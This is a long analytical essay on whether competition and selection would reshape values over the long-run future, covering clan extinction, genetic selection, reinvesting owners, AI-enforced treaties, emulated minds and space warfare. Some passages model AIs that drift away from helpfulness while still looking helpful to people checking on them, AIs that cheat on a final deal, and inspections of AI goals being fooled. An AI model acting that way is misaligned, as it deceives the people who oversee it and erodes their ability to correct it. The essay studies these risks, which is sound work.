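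### Clans in New Guinea

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' records from New Guinea to estimate how often whole groups die out. According to Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they found that 18 per cent of clans among the Mae Enga, a highland people, disappeared in each 25-year generation. War killed about 35 per cent of Mae Enga men. Among other peoples, the rate at which groups died out ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent per generation, with a median of 16.7. Typically, a clan disappeared when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans.

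These rates limit how fast a custom can spread by helping clans survive. Suppose a custom protects clans completely, clans without it die out at the median rate, and all surviving clans are equally likely to found new ones on the empty land. The custom then takes about 50 generations, or 1,260 years, to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of clans. At the highest rate it takes about 610 years, and at the lowest about 14,000. If the custom only halves the risk of dying out, the same spread takes about 2,400 years at the median rate. Refugees would slow the spread further if they took their old customs with them.

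Customs shared by a whole people would spread even more slowly. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which Turchin takes as a sign that its peoples rarely displace one another. He argues that mountains and forest keep wars small there, whereas a single people could spread its language across thousands of kilometres of open Eurasian steppe.

Copying can be much faster, as when the villagers of Irakia adopted their neighbours' customs. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that such copying involves no selection in the biological sense, although many researchers count it as group selection. This report treats it as people changing their minds.

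### Genes in Iceland

Genetic selection is slower still, but large samples now let researchers measure it within a century. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) scored Icelanders on about 620,000 points in the genome where people differ, weighting each point by its link with schooling among 278,948 people outside Iceland. The score explained only 3.74 per cent of the variation in education among Icelanders.

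They then compared the scores of 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975 with the number of children each had. Each additional standard deviation in score went with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men, mainly because people with higher scores started families later. As a result, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take about 1,000 years. People with high scores also live longer, so the oldest participants are a biased sample. But the decline calculated from family sizes and parents' ages was nearly the same as the decline in scores among people born since 1940.

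The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education. Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic influence may be declining nearly three times as fast as the score, if the missing part affects fertility in the same way, and that this would lower average IQ by 0.30 points per decade. Yet a review of earlier studies found that IQ scores rose by 3.0 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, probably because living conditions changed. If Iceland had a similar rise, changes in living conditions raised scores ten times as fast as selection lowered them.

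Kong and colleagues' score measures a genetic tendency to stay in school rather than a value, but they suspect that it partly reflects long-term planning and a willingness to wait for rewards. If so, selection through reproduction has been working against patience in Iceland, while in the market models that Blume and Easley surveyed, patience helps people accumulate wealth. Patience could then become less common even as patient people come to control more wealth.

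Genetic selection may change direction too often to carry any trait very far. Kong and colleagues note that genes that help people get an education must have spread at some point in our past. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* cites several studies that agree with the Icelandic result but describes the effects as small.

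### What can outrun selection

Culture usually changes faster than bodies. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 measured changes in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 changes in the size and shape of animals. Change looks faster over short periods, because some of it reverses over long ones, so the paper compares the two over equal periods. Over one year, a typical artefact measurement changed by 2.2 per cent and a typical animal measurement by 1.4 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the figures were 42 and 6 per cent.

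The difference would probably be larger for an animal that breeds as slowly as humans do. Inside Science quotes Perreault making a similar objection to a later study that compared culture with animals whose generations last about a year. His own figures are also limited, because arrowheads are not values and their length can change through invention, copying or chance as well as selection.

People can change their minds about values quickly. In Gallup's polls, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. For selection alone to cause that change, the number of people who approved would have had to grow more than nine percentage points a year faster than the rest of the population for 63 years.

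**New values** also keep appearing among the winners' heirs and employees. If a fraction *u* of the fastest growers' wealth passes each year to people with other values, and those people's wealth grows more slowly by *d*, the other values eventually settle at a share of about

*u* / *d*

If *u* is 0.1 per cent a year and *d* is one percentage point, they keep 10 per cent of all wealth indefinitely. If *d* rises to ten points, they keep 1 per cent. If *u* is greater than *d*, they end up with nearly all the wealth.

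In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that rapid technological change prevents selective sweeps, in which one practice displaces all the others, because it can change which practices are advantageous before any of them takes over. He illustrates this with the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a criticism only if the next war will be different. If technology stagnated, selection would again have time to act, and the practices best suited to that level of technology might dominate indefinitely.

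Suppose that every 50 years a new technology arrives that is equally likely to make either of two ways of running a firm grow one percentage point faster than the other. Gains in one period then tend to cancel losses in another, so a shift in their shares as large as one from 1 to 99 per cent typically takes about 17,000 years, compared with 919 years if the same one always grows faster. If one of them grows faster in 60 per cent of periods, its average advantage is 0.2 points, and the same shift takes about 4,600 years.

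Technological change protects people who spend their returns from selection much less than it protects a particular kind of firm. Railways, electricity and computers each changed which businesses were worth owning, but under all of them a fortune grew faster if its owner reinvested the returns. Technological change prevents selection only on values whose effect on growth depends on current technology.

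### What AI changes

AI could widen differences in growth. If explosive economic growth doubled wealth every year, the spender's share of wealth would fall from 99 to 1 per cent in about 66 years, provided such growth could last that long.

AI systems also go through generations faster than people do. Lo and Zhao, in the model where AIs compete to reproduce and may help people, define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment. At three months to a year per cycle, 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. They prove that a family of AIs which grows faster but starts out smaller than a rival needs, on average, at least this many generations to catch up:

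ln(rival's size / its own size) / advantage in growth per generation

A family that starts at a hundredth of its rival's size and grows 1 per cent faster per generation needs at least 460 generations to match its rival's size. That takes at least 115 years if a generation lasts three months, or 460 years if it lasts a year.

Selection among AIs could take centuries. In one set of simulations, people first penalise AIs that do not help them and then stop. The AI population then takes a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to approach its new long-run mix, or 12 to 45 human generations if each contains 50 AI generations. During the first human generation, at least 87 per cent of the AIs' actions are still helpful on average, even in a case where the long-run figure is 20 per cent. People who checked after twenty years might therefore wrongly conclude that the AIs would stay helpful.

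AIs that can improve themselves need not wait for selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) simulates a population in which, after the environment changes, only one member in 10,000 behaves in the way that now gives the fastest growth. It measures how long the population takes to eliminate 99 per cent of the resulting loss of growth.

| How the population adapts | Generations |
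|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, plus learning that members pass on | 22 |
| The same, plus testing one new variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

In this example, learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap between old and best behaviour in each generation, and a new variant closes up to half of it. With selection alone, adaptation takes longer the rarer the best behaviour is at the start, and never happens if nobody has it. With learning, the number of people who start with the best behaviour hardly matters.

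These results are mostly about methods. If the reinvestor's AI finds a better way to run factories, the spender's AI can copy it within months and still buy paintings with the proceeds. Faster learning of this kind would shrink the differences in growth that come from skill, but not those that come from spending. Values would change this fast only if AIs could revise their own goals and judged the revisions by how much growth they brought.

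Lo and Zhao also consider AIs that search for improvements by the wrong standard, so that more search brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection may correct the error only slowly, because near the best behaviour the loss of growth is proportional to the square of the error. In their example, the best policy is to take a certain action 60 per cent of the time. By their formula, AIs that take it 50 per cent of the time would need about 460 generations to fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population, and AIs that take it 55 per cent of the time would need about 1,800. Values that require only a slight departure from the best policy could therefore last a very long time. The same is not true of values that require spending, because an owner who halves the spending only doubles the time selection takes.

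Longer-lived owners may strengthen selection more than faster copying would, because fewer fortunes would pass to heirs with other values. If reinvestors passed on their values no more reliably than the German families Ohler studied passed on status, about 63 per cent per generation, they would lose about 1.5 per cent of their wealth each year to people with other values. That loss would more than cancel a growth advantage of one percentage point. If AI trustees cut the loss to 0.01 per cent a year, people with other values would end up with only 1 per cent of all wealth, even if the reinvestors' growth advantage stayed the same.

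### When slowness only postpones the result

The slowness of selection is a good objection to forecasts about the next few generations, but a poor one to Hanson's, which extends up to a million years. If spenders start with 99 per cent of all wealth and their wealth grows one percentage point a year slower than that of reinvestors, they still have 93 per cent after 200 years. Over a million years, even a difference of a thousandth of a percentage point would leave reinvestors with almost all the wealth, provided it lasted.

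Selection may not finish, because growth could end first. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much. If the reinvestor's wealth grew by that factor and then stopped growing, it would have doubled about 44 times. A spender who started with 99 per cent of the wealth and spent a fifth of the returns would still have about 18 per cent. Settling other stars would allow more doublings, which would shrink the spender's share further.

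Changes of mind and new values can hold selection back for much longer, but only while owners listen to argument, die, or leave their heirs free to choose. If owners hand their fortunes to AIs with fixed instructions, a difference in growth that had been harmless for centuries could start to matter.

An end to technological change would give selection the steady conditions that Assadi describes, but it would probably slow the growth through which the reinvestor gains on the spender. Their shares might then barely move, unless owners could seize each other's property as farmers took foragers' land.

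## Whether coordination could stop the selection

Changes of mind and limits on growth can hold selection back without anyone planning it. People could also try to stop it deliberately, by agreeing to compete less or by forcing each other to. In the talk that discussed Locusts, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes contests that an agreement could end from those it could not.

Suppose the two owners both want an unclaimed island worth 50 units. If each spends 20 units on faster ships, each still has an even chance of arriving first, so on average each gains 25 units and spends 20. If they split the island and build no ships, each gains 25 and spends nothing. Both would want a treaty if each could trust the other to keep it. Arms races and Alexander's fish farms are contests of this kind.

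Suppose one owner wants to expand as fast as possible and does not care what the expansion uses up, as Locusts do. That owner places no value on saving 20 units and loses by slowing down. The other owner has nothing to offer in exchange, and would only lose the island by holding back to set an example. Other people can restrain such an owner by force, or stop anyone from creating one, but no deal would be better for both sides.

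The original two-owner case is closer to this second kind. If both owners spent a fifth of their returns, the spender would keep half of the wealth, but a reinvestor who wants growth for its own sake would be worse off. Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" works for herdsmen who would all rather save the pasture. A herdsman who wanted the largest possible herd would not agree to it, so the others would have to outvote him.

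### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considered what people could do if competition favoured beings that gave up leisure, or even consciousness, to work more efficiently. He did not claim that this would happen, but he thought that if it did, only a singleton could stop it.

One such measure is to stop these beings from appearing. Error-correcting codes could prevent accidental changes when minds are copied, but minds would also change as they learned, gained new abilities or exchanged parts. Preventing all of these changes might require society to ban experimentation. The ban would also come too late, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead.

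One proposal is to let people who value leisure pay for it themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough. More productive rivals might steal from these people or claim unowned resources first. Some of their heirs would come to value other things instead, so the group would shrink unless as many outsiders joined it. Finally, a million people might all want the distant future to contain joyful lives, but each could leave the others to pay for it.

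A single country could protect leisure by law, but "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level", as countries that put output first outgrew it. Its leaders might even repeal the law before that happened, once they foresaw it.

The argument against local protection is weaker if protection costs a fixed sum, because a growing country would then lose little of its share. Even a country that fell behind could keep its way of life if nobody could invade it. Bostrom recognises that people can lose a competition by dying out or by holding an ever smaller fraction of all resources. He counts the second as a disaster too, because the winners would use up matter and energy that others could have put to better use. Protecting a country from invasion would therefore not satisfy him if its share kept shrinking.

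Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, listed the powers that a singleton would need. It must be able to block any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, including who holds which territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. Inside its borders, the singleton would have to change which ways of life bring an advantage and perhaps forbid the most dangerous kinds of AI. It could tolerate efficient, joyless machines, which might be very useful, as long as they did not crowd out everyone else.

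A singleton could be a state, but Bostrom also lists a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine that works unnoticed in the background, and a moral code whose followers favour each other, which gives everyone else a reason to join.

Distance makes coordination harder, because a government on Earth could not supervise colonists thousands of light-years away. Bostrom suggests sending only colonists who have a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law requiring them to pass that desire on. The singleton could delay settlement until it knew how to make such colonists. His remedy therefore relies on value-stable minds as much as Shulman's probes do. If nobody can build such minds, the singleton will break up as it spreads.

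### Three ways to prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi accepts Bostrom's worry but thinks there is more than one way to avoid the outcome. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still be good. Competition between shops in a market that people deliberately set up does not make a future evolutionary, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied.

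He names three conditions that could each prevent it.

A world government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that help their users compete but that nobody wants to see spread. Countries might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 to 15 per cent of world output, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 to 95 per cent. This overstates the parallel, because a country that started at 15 per cent and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 76 per cent.

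**Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent parties can sometimes enforce rules on each other. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers monitored this themselves.

States find this harder, partly because they cannot guarantee that they will keep an agreement later. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving it 60 per cent of the disputed land, but the extra land would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest. Researchers have proposed that countries deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. Assadi also mentions the argument that wealth makes people readier to bargain,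 because those who already have plenty gain little satisfaction from seizing more. That argument depends on human psychology, and it would no longer hold if selection favoured owners who never tired of growth.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because people could ignore their competitors without losing control of their own future. Before ships could reach them, for example, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands were safe from farmers who would have outnumbered them. Assadi adds that such an advantage would let patient groups like Shulman's colonists stop competing once they were safe.

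Assadi thinks it is difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions were missing. Anyone who agrees can calculate a minimum probability for it:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no figures, so those in the table are only illustrative.

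| | Hopeful | Middling | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| No strong coordination, given the above | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| No strong defensive advantage, given both | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Minimum probability of an evolutionary future | 10% | 25% | 58% |

The product is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. For someone equally confident about each condition, the minimum falls below 1 per cent only if they are more than 78 per cent sure of each one, even assuming that the earlier ones have failed. These figures leave out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance is 20 per cent, the middling estimate falls from 25 to 20 per cent.

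The calculation depends on the assumption that competition always wins unless one of the three conditions stops it. But growth might end first, or people might keep changing their minds faster than selection acts. If only half of the worlds without any of the three conditions developed in a direction nobody wanted, the middling estimate would be 13 per cent. The term "evolutionary future" also covers more than the dream-time argument's conclusion. It would include a permanent arms race between countries whose people still loved music, even though nobody's values had disappeared.

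The three conditions also have to last. Suppose a world government has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving for 10,000. C. G. Darwin raised this objection to limits on population, and it applies to treaties as well.

### Treaties that AIs enforce

MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that AI could make agreements last indefinitely. Two countries would write a treaty and train an AI to interpret and enforce it. They would then build all their military and police AIs and robots to obey the treaty, and each would check the other's machines. A government that later changed its mind could not break the treaty by force, because its own army would not help. This could solve the problem of the 60 per cent split, since the stronger country could not take more later.

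The difficult part is the checking, which MacAskill thinks would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Assadi illustrates how inspection can fail with a 2015 programming contest, in which contestants had to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked correct to expert readers but could give false results. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. An AI's internal workings are far harder to read than a short program.

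Because an owner who reinvests can outgrow one who spends without attacking them, even a perfectly enforced peace would not stop it from happening. To prevent that, a treaty would have to limit growth, the settlement of space or the kinds of AI that people may create. Owners who want growth for its own sake would refuse to sign, so the rest would have to impose the limits while those owners were still weak.

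On Earth there may be time for coordination to stop the selection. Even an owner whose wealth grows ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else's would need about 92 years to go from a millionth of all wealth to 1 per cent. A government could notice such a fortune long before it became dangerous, unless its owner hid it or sent it into space.

### How much depends on defence

In the middling column of the table, the minimum is 25 per cent. It would fall to 8 per cent if the chance that there is no strong defensive advantage were 20 per cent instead of 60, and rise to 38 per cent if that chance were 90 per cent.

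On Earth, new weapons have repeatedly shifted the advantage between attackers and defenders. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders for a time. Nuclear weapons now protect some states from much richer ones, but Assadi points out that if only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the world.

Distance could give defenders a more lasting advantage in space. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge, who warns that he is not a physicist, considers wars between civilisations that each fill a galaxy. Attackers in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, could fire enormous lasers, but they would see each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that kept changing course.

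A missile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light could steer towards a moving target, but it would arrive almost 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and defenders would only have to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would be easy to see as it slowed down, and would have to fight far from its supplies. Hiding in scattered habitats would waste some energy compared with building around stars, but attackers would probably use more resources in a war than they could gain.

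If Millidge is right, colonists could stop competing once they had settled their galaxies, and Locusts could not take those galaxies from them. But defence would not stop Locusts from reaching empty galaxies first, and it would then protect the Locusts too. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so the race might be short and start soon after advanced AI. Any agreement on how to divide space would have to come before the spacecraft launch, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

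Defence also fails against weapons that destroy everything at once. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. The more independent star systems there are, the more likely it is that one of them sets off such a disaster. If each of a million systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so per year, the chance that at least one would do so within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. Nobody knows whether such weapons are possible. If they are, even well-defended colonies would need some form of shared government.

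### The dangers of central control

Hanson thinks that coordinating to limit competition could be worse than letting it continue. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he describes two ways values might stop changing. One power might take over and forbid change, or competition among many might slowly settle on the fittest values. MacAskill wanted institutions strong enough to limit competition while people spent centuries debating what kind of future to aim for. Hanson objects that institutions with that much power could themselves fix values permanently, and probably much sooner than competition would.

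MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in his book. He writes that people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop something worse from becoming permanent, and he calls this the lock-in paradox. But according to Hanson, MacAskill does not consider that the institutions he favours might be the ones to take over.

Hanson also doubts that a long-lived ruler would have stable values. Cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change, and old software decays even though it can be copied perfectly. However, the later Forethought essay argues that a government that is secure for ten years can use that time to find ways to stay secure for another twenty, then forty, until its hold is permanent. If so, central control could stop selection, but Hanson would have even more reason to fear it. Otherwise, a world government might keep its power while its values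 changed, with no competitors left to correct it.

A bad world government would also be harder to escape than a bad national one. Bostrom points out that when one state stagnates, people can leave, ideas arrive from abroad, and neighbours may overtake it or intervene. None of this would happen under a singleton. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a worldwide totalitarian state could survive stagnation, and might prefer it, because rulers find it easier to forbid all change than to judge which changes threaten them.

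Bostrom replies that a good singleton could keep many different societies and intervene only to enforce a few basic rules. That would preserve variety and give people somewhere to move to. But it helps only if the singleton starts out good and stays good, and the people most eager to rule the world may be the least suited to it. Assadi suggests that coordination among many states may be a more promising aim than world government.

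### Rivals inside and outside

A world government would end competition between states, but its own members would still compete. *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a forum post by an evolutionary psychologist, argues that selection would continue among both rulers and subjects. Over thousands of generations, any inherited trait that helped people evade control would spread, much as gazelles evolve new ways to escape cheetahs. In the discussion below the post, the psychologist argues that an AI ruler with fixed values would be an easy target, and that one that adapted would not keep its values.

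That dilemma conflates goals with methods. An AI could keep the same goal and still change its tactics whenever its subjects learned to evade them, and it could adapt within days while they needed generations. One reply to the post points out that animals' bodies have kept their cells from multiplying at the body's expense for hundreds of millions of years. Bodies do this partly by starting again from a single cell in each generation, which leaves most cancers behind. Reloading the original AI from storage, as MacAskill suggests, would give a government a similar fresh start.

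Competition between parts of the government could be harder to suppress than rebellion. If ministries that exaggerate threats receive larger budgets, they will grow at the expense of honest ones, and their staff will train the next generation of officials, all without breaking any law. Bostrom's singleton would therefore have to monitor which practices spread within its own institutions as closely as it watched for enemies.

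Even a singleton that solved these problems might eventually meet aliens that had never restrained themselves. Hanson expects this in roughly a billion years, while Carlsmith suspects that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach. If any are, the outcome again depends on whether defence is easier than attack. A peaceful civilisation that could defend its galaxies would miss out only on those that the aliens reached first. If attack were easier, the civilisation would have to start arming long before the aliens arrived, and would then face the same pressures that it had created a singleton to escape.

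## What values would remain, and how bad that would be

If nobody stops the selection, it could lead to two very different worlds. In one, a vast number of minds earn barely enough to keep running, but they still fall in love, pray and tell stories. In the other, those who control resources want only to control more. These outcomes are distinct because poverty limits what minds can afford without limiting what they care about. Both could exist in one economy if owners who wanted only to expand employed poor workers with ordinary human feelings.

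### A poor world of human minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes in detail what the poor world might be like. He supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. This emulation, or em, has the original person's memories, skills and habits. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can copy the best one a thousand times, so wages fall. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. A commenter on a review by Bayesian Investor (2016) guesses that a typical em would earn about 10 per cent more than subsistence.

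Hanson's ems are poor but not hungry or ill. They work perhaps 12 hours a day and spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. Compared with people in rich countries today, they care more about honour, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about leisure, travel and variety. They don't need sex to reproduce, but many still want lovers and partners. Hanson thinks their interest in art, sex and parenting might weaken but would probably not disappear.

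In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander describes how a firm could give ems (emulated human minds) endless holidays at almost no cost. One em spends every day on holiday. Each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of it, puts them to work for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure, but at any moment 99.9 per cent of the ems are working. Competition would then remove nearly all holidays, even though the ems would still love and remember them.

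Deleting copies would also select for certain beliefs about death. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a short-lived copy as forgetting a day's work rather than as dying. An em that saw it as dying would refuse such jobs, so employers would make fewer copies of it.

Human values survive in Hanson's scenario largely because he assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks to them. He also suggests that the era might last only a year or two. Typical ems run a thousand times faster than we do, so they would experience this as one or two thousand years, but it is still an early stage compared with the million years of his 2009 essay. He expected ems to arrive before other kinds of AI were even halfway to human abilities. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, and companies that build minds without copying a brain need not give them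 human feelings.

Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), argues that even copying people would narrow human nature a great deal. He asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson expects ems to be married, religious and extraverted more often than we are, because productive people today tend to be. But he also expects most wages to go to copies of only about a thousand people, and the top thousand out of eight billion may not share the traits that are typical of productive people.

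### Whether the workers would be happy

*This is the Dream Time* claims that our descendants will be "basically happy" near subsistence, and *The Age of Em* gives this claim more support. Hanson points out that productive people are happier than others today, and that poverty hurts less when nearly everyone is poor. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging such a life by imagining ourselves in it. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families, but employers would copy only a minority of people, who may not mind living that way.

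*Superintelligence 18*, a summary of Bostrom's discussion, raises the question of whether happiness helps anyone work harder. Competition will favour cheerful workers if it does, or frightened ones if fear works better. Caplan suspects that employers would threaten ems with pain. Hanson replies that employers today hardly ever use pain, so it probably doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit, but that Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and that fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

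Hanson also thinks that enslaving ems would bring little profit, since their wages would barely exceed their running costs. That removes the motive of saving on wages, but an employer who could frighten workers into producing 10 per cent more would still have a large advantage in an economy with such thin margins. Ems might therefore need laws against mistreatment as much as a cheerful temperament.

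### Minds that only work

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom drops the assumption that nobody can redesign minds. Uploaded people find it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialist program than to do it themselves. They then buy language skills, and eventually hire a program to run their personal affairs. Programs that follow a common standard work together better, so more and more minds adopt it. Some people keep doing their own thinking, as others grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out. In the end, a rich and complicated economy may remain with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom compares its parts to corporations, which can be very complex without feeling anything themselves.

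In Bostrom's other scenario, workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work that slightly improves some measure of output. They outcompete minds that enjoy friendship, games and music for their own sake, which he calls eudaemonic agents. He argues only that we have no strong reason to rule out either outcome.

Consciousness would have to meet several conditions to be a competitive cost:

- Unconscious systems can do all the work that conscious ones do.
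- Leaving consciousness out saves energy or computing power, or allows a better design.
- Consciousness brings no benefit that covers its cost, such as better learning or a display that impresses partners.
- Designers, or selection among many designs, can find the cheaper version.

Nobody knows whether these conditions hold. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala 2012) lists an inability to become mindless outsourcers among the things that might save human nature. In a comment on Caplan's criticisms, Hanson notes that we know of no "self-awareness" part of the brain that anyone could remove while leaving the rest working. Bostrom accepts that mental skills may have to fit together so closely that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind. But he adds that human minds may be efficient only given the limits of neurons, which computers don't share.

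Competition could eliminate play more easily. A child plays partly to learn, but an AI might learn as much by planning its own experiments, without enjoying them. Rest is even less secure, since a firm can replace a tired em (an emulated human brain) with a rested copy.

Competitive pressure threatens workers more than owners. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an owner with a thousand factories could stay conscious and play chess all day for a negligible part of their wealth. Bostrom's outsourcers lose more than such an owner because they also hand over decisions about what to use their wealth for.

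### Whether competition would produce love and fairness again

Bostrom asks whether competition would erase human values. Beren Millidge (2025) argued in a talk that competition produced them. In his account, affection benefits animals that may later need each other's help, and play and curiosity make them explore. Anger and envy lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful, which keeps dealings fair. Cultures then built ideals such as duty, charity and justice on these drives, because such ideals help large groups cooperate. Millidge thinks competing AIs might develop similar values. He also disagrees with Alexander's view that spare resources protect human values, and thinks they mostly let values drift at random, usually for the worse.

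Millidge argues that competition also sustains variety. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced all the others. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one type spreads, others adapt to exploit its weaknesses, so rare types with different habits do better.

Something similar could happen among owners. Suppose that most of them invest in the same way, so that those with unusual tastes find bargains. If *x* is the unusual owners' share of all wealth, and their values cost them *c* percentage points of growth a year, suppose their wealth grows faster than everyone else's by

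2 − 5*x* − *c*

percentage points. If their values cost nothing, their share settles at 40 per cent. If their values cost one point, it settles at 20 per cent, and if they cost two points or more, it falls towards zero. Being rare can therefore pay for a costly value, but only up to a limit. The value must also be what brings the advantage. If the bargains come from buying neglected forests, an expansionist can buy forests too, without loving trees.

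Millidge lists six conditions under which cooperative values evolve. The table applies them to owners whose AIs obey them.

| Condition | Would it hold among these owners? |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power, so that groups can restrain a bully | Less and less, as the fastest growers pull ahead |
| Dealings from which both sides gain | For trade, yes; for a race to claim empty territory, much less |
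| A risk of cheating, which keeps values such as honesty useful | Perhaps not, if AIs can inspect each other's goals |
| Memory and reputation | Probably, since AIs can keep full records |
| Good communication | Probably |
| Limits on calculation, so that people rely on simple moral rules | Less and less, as AIs improve |

The dream-time argument most directly undermines the condition of equal power. Millidge notes that an agent can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all the others together. Until a reinvestor owns half of all wealth, which could take centuries, the others could band together and win. If there were many reinvestors of equal size, they would still have reason to deal fairly with each other, but not with spenders who had become too small to help or harm them.

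An example shows why limits on calculation matter. Suppose two owners make ten deals, and each gains 3 from every honest deal. An owner who cheats gains 5 from that deal but only 1 from each later deal, because the victim has become wary. An owner who is always honest gains 30 in total, while one who cheats in the first deal gains 14. An AI that can tell which deal will be the last might cheat only then, which would bring its owner 32. People who can't predict so well do better with a firm rule against cheating, and may come to value honesty for itself.

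One critic in the discussion of Millidge's talk argued that allies who cooperate because it benefits them will betray each other when it no longer does, and that the friendship worth preserving is the kind people value for its own sake. Another compared cooperating AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but don't matter in themselves. But real loyalty might be an advantage if AIs can inspect each other. For example, an owner who could see that another owner's AI would cheat on the tenth deal might refuse to trade, and prefer a partner whose AI would never cheat.

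Other critics thought AIs would need each other less than people do, because an AI with more computing power could copy itself instead of finding friends. Even if AIs did evolve affection, it might be as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. One critic pointed out that human kindness evolved among people of similar power, and that people often treat other animals badly. A defender of the talk conceded that competition does not always produce goodness, and that AIs might cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

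In an interview for ForeCast, *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith gives a more general reason for doubt. He imagines a small fish that creates a middle-sized fish, which could then create a big fish that would eat the middle-sized one. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still want the process to stop. Similarly, even if people owe their capacity for love to competition, that gives them no reason to expect more competition to preserve it.

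### What an expansionist world might contain

Carlsmith thinks a world of pure expansionists might hold more of value than the word "locust" suggests, and he now regrets using it. Locusts are stupid and a cancer dies with its host, but agents that kept winning a race across space would have to understand the universe extremely well. Their technology would probably consist of many specialised parts rather than identical grey goo. They might also keep developing different strategies, as species do in an ecosystem.

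Knowledge and variety may be little comfort if nobody experiences them. In the interview, Carlsmith imagines looking out at such a universe and finding nothing to say except that the machines are very detailed. He cares more about what the minds that run it are like. He raises the possibility that any mind that can examine itself and model its place in the world is conscious. If so, selection could not remove consciousness without making minds less capable. He is more doubtful that beauty would survive, since missiles work well without being beautiful, or that love would, since agents that cooperate with useful partners may still neglect the weak.

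An expansionist world would not be good just because its inhabitants were conscious. They would probably still fight wars, and if they mostly suffered, a world without consciousness would be better.

Very intelligent minds might also discover moral truths, if there are any. Carlsmith replies that selection could still favour those who cared less about acting on them. He compares this to a branch of mathematics in which making mistakes somehow gave people more power. General intelligence would help people get the answers right, but strong enough selection for power would produce minds that got that branch wrong. The outcome then depends on when competition ends, because winners who still cared a little about what is good could act on it once they had no rivals.

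### Whose standards should decide

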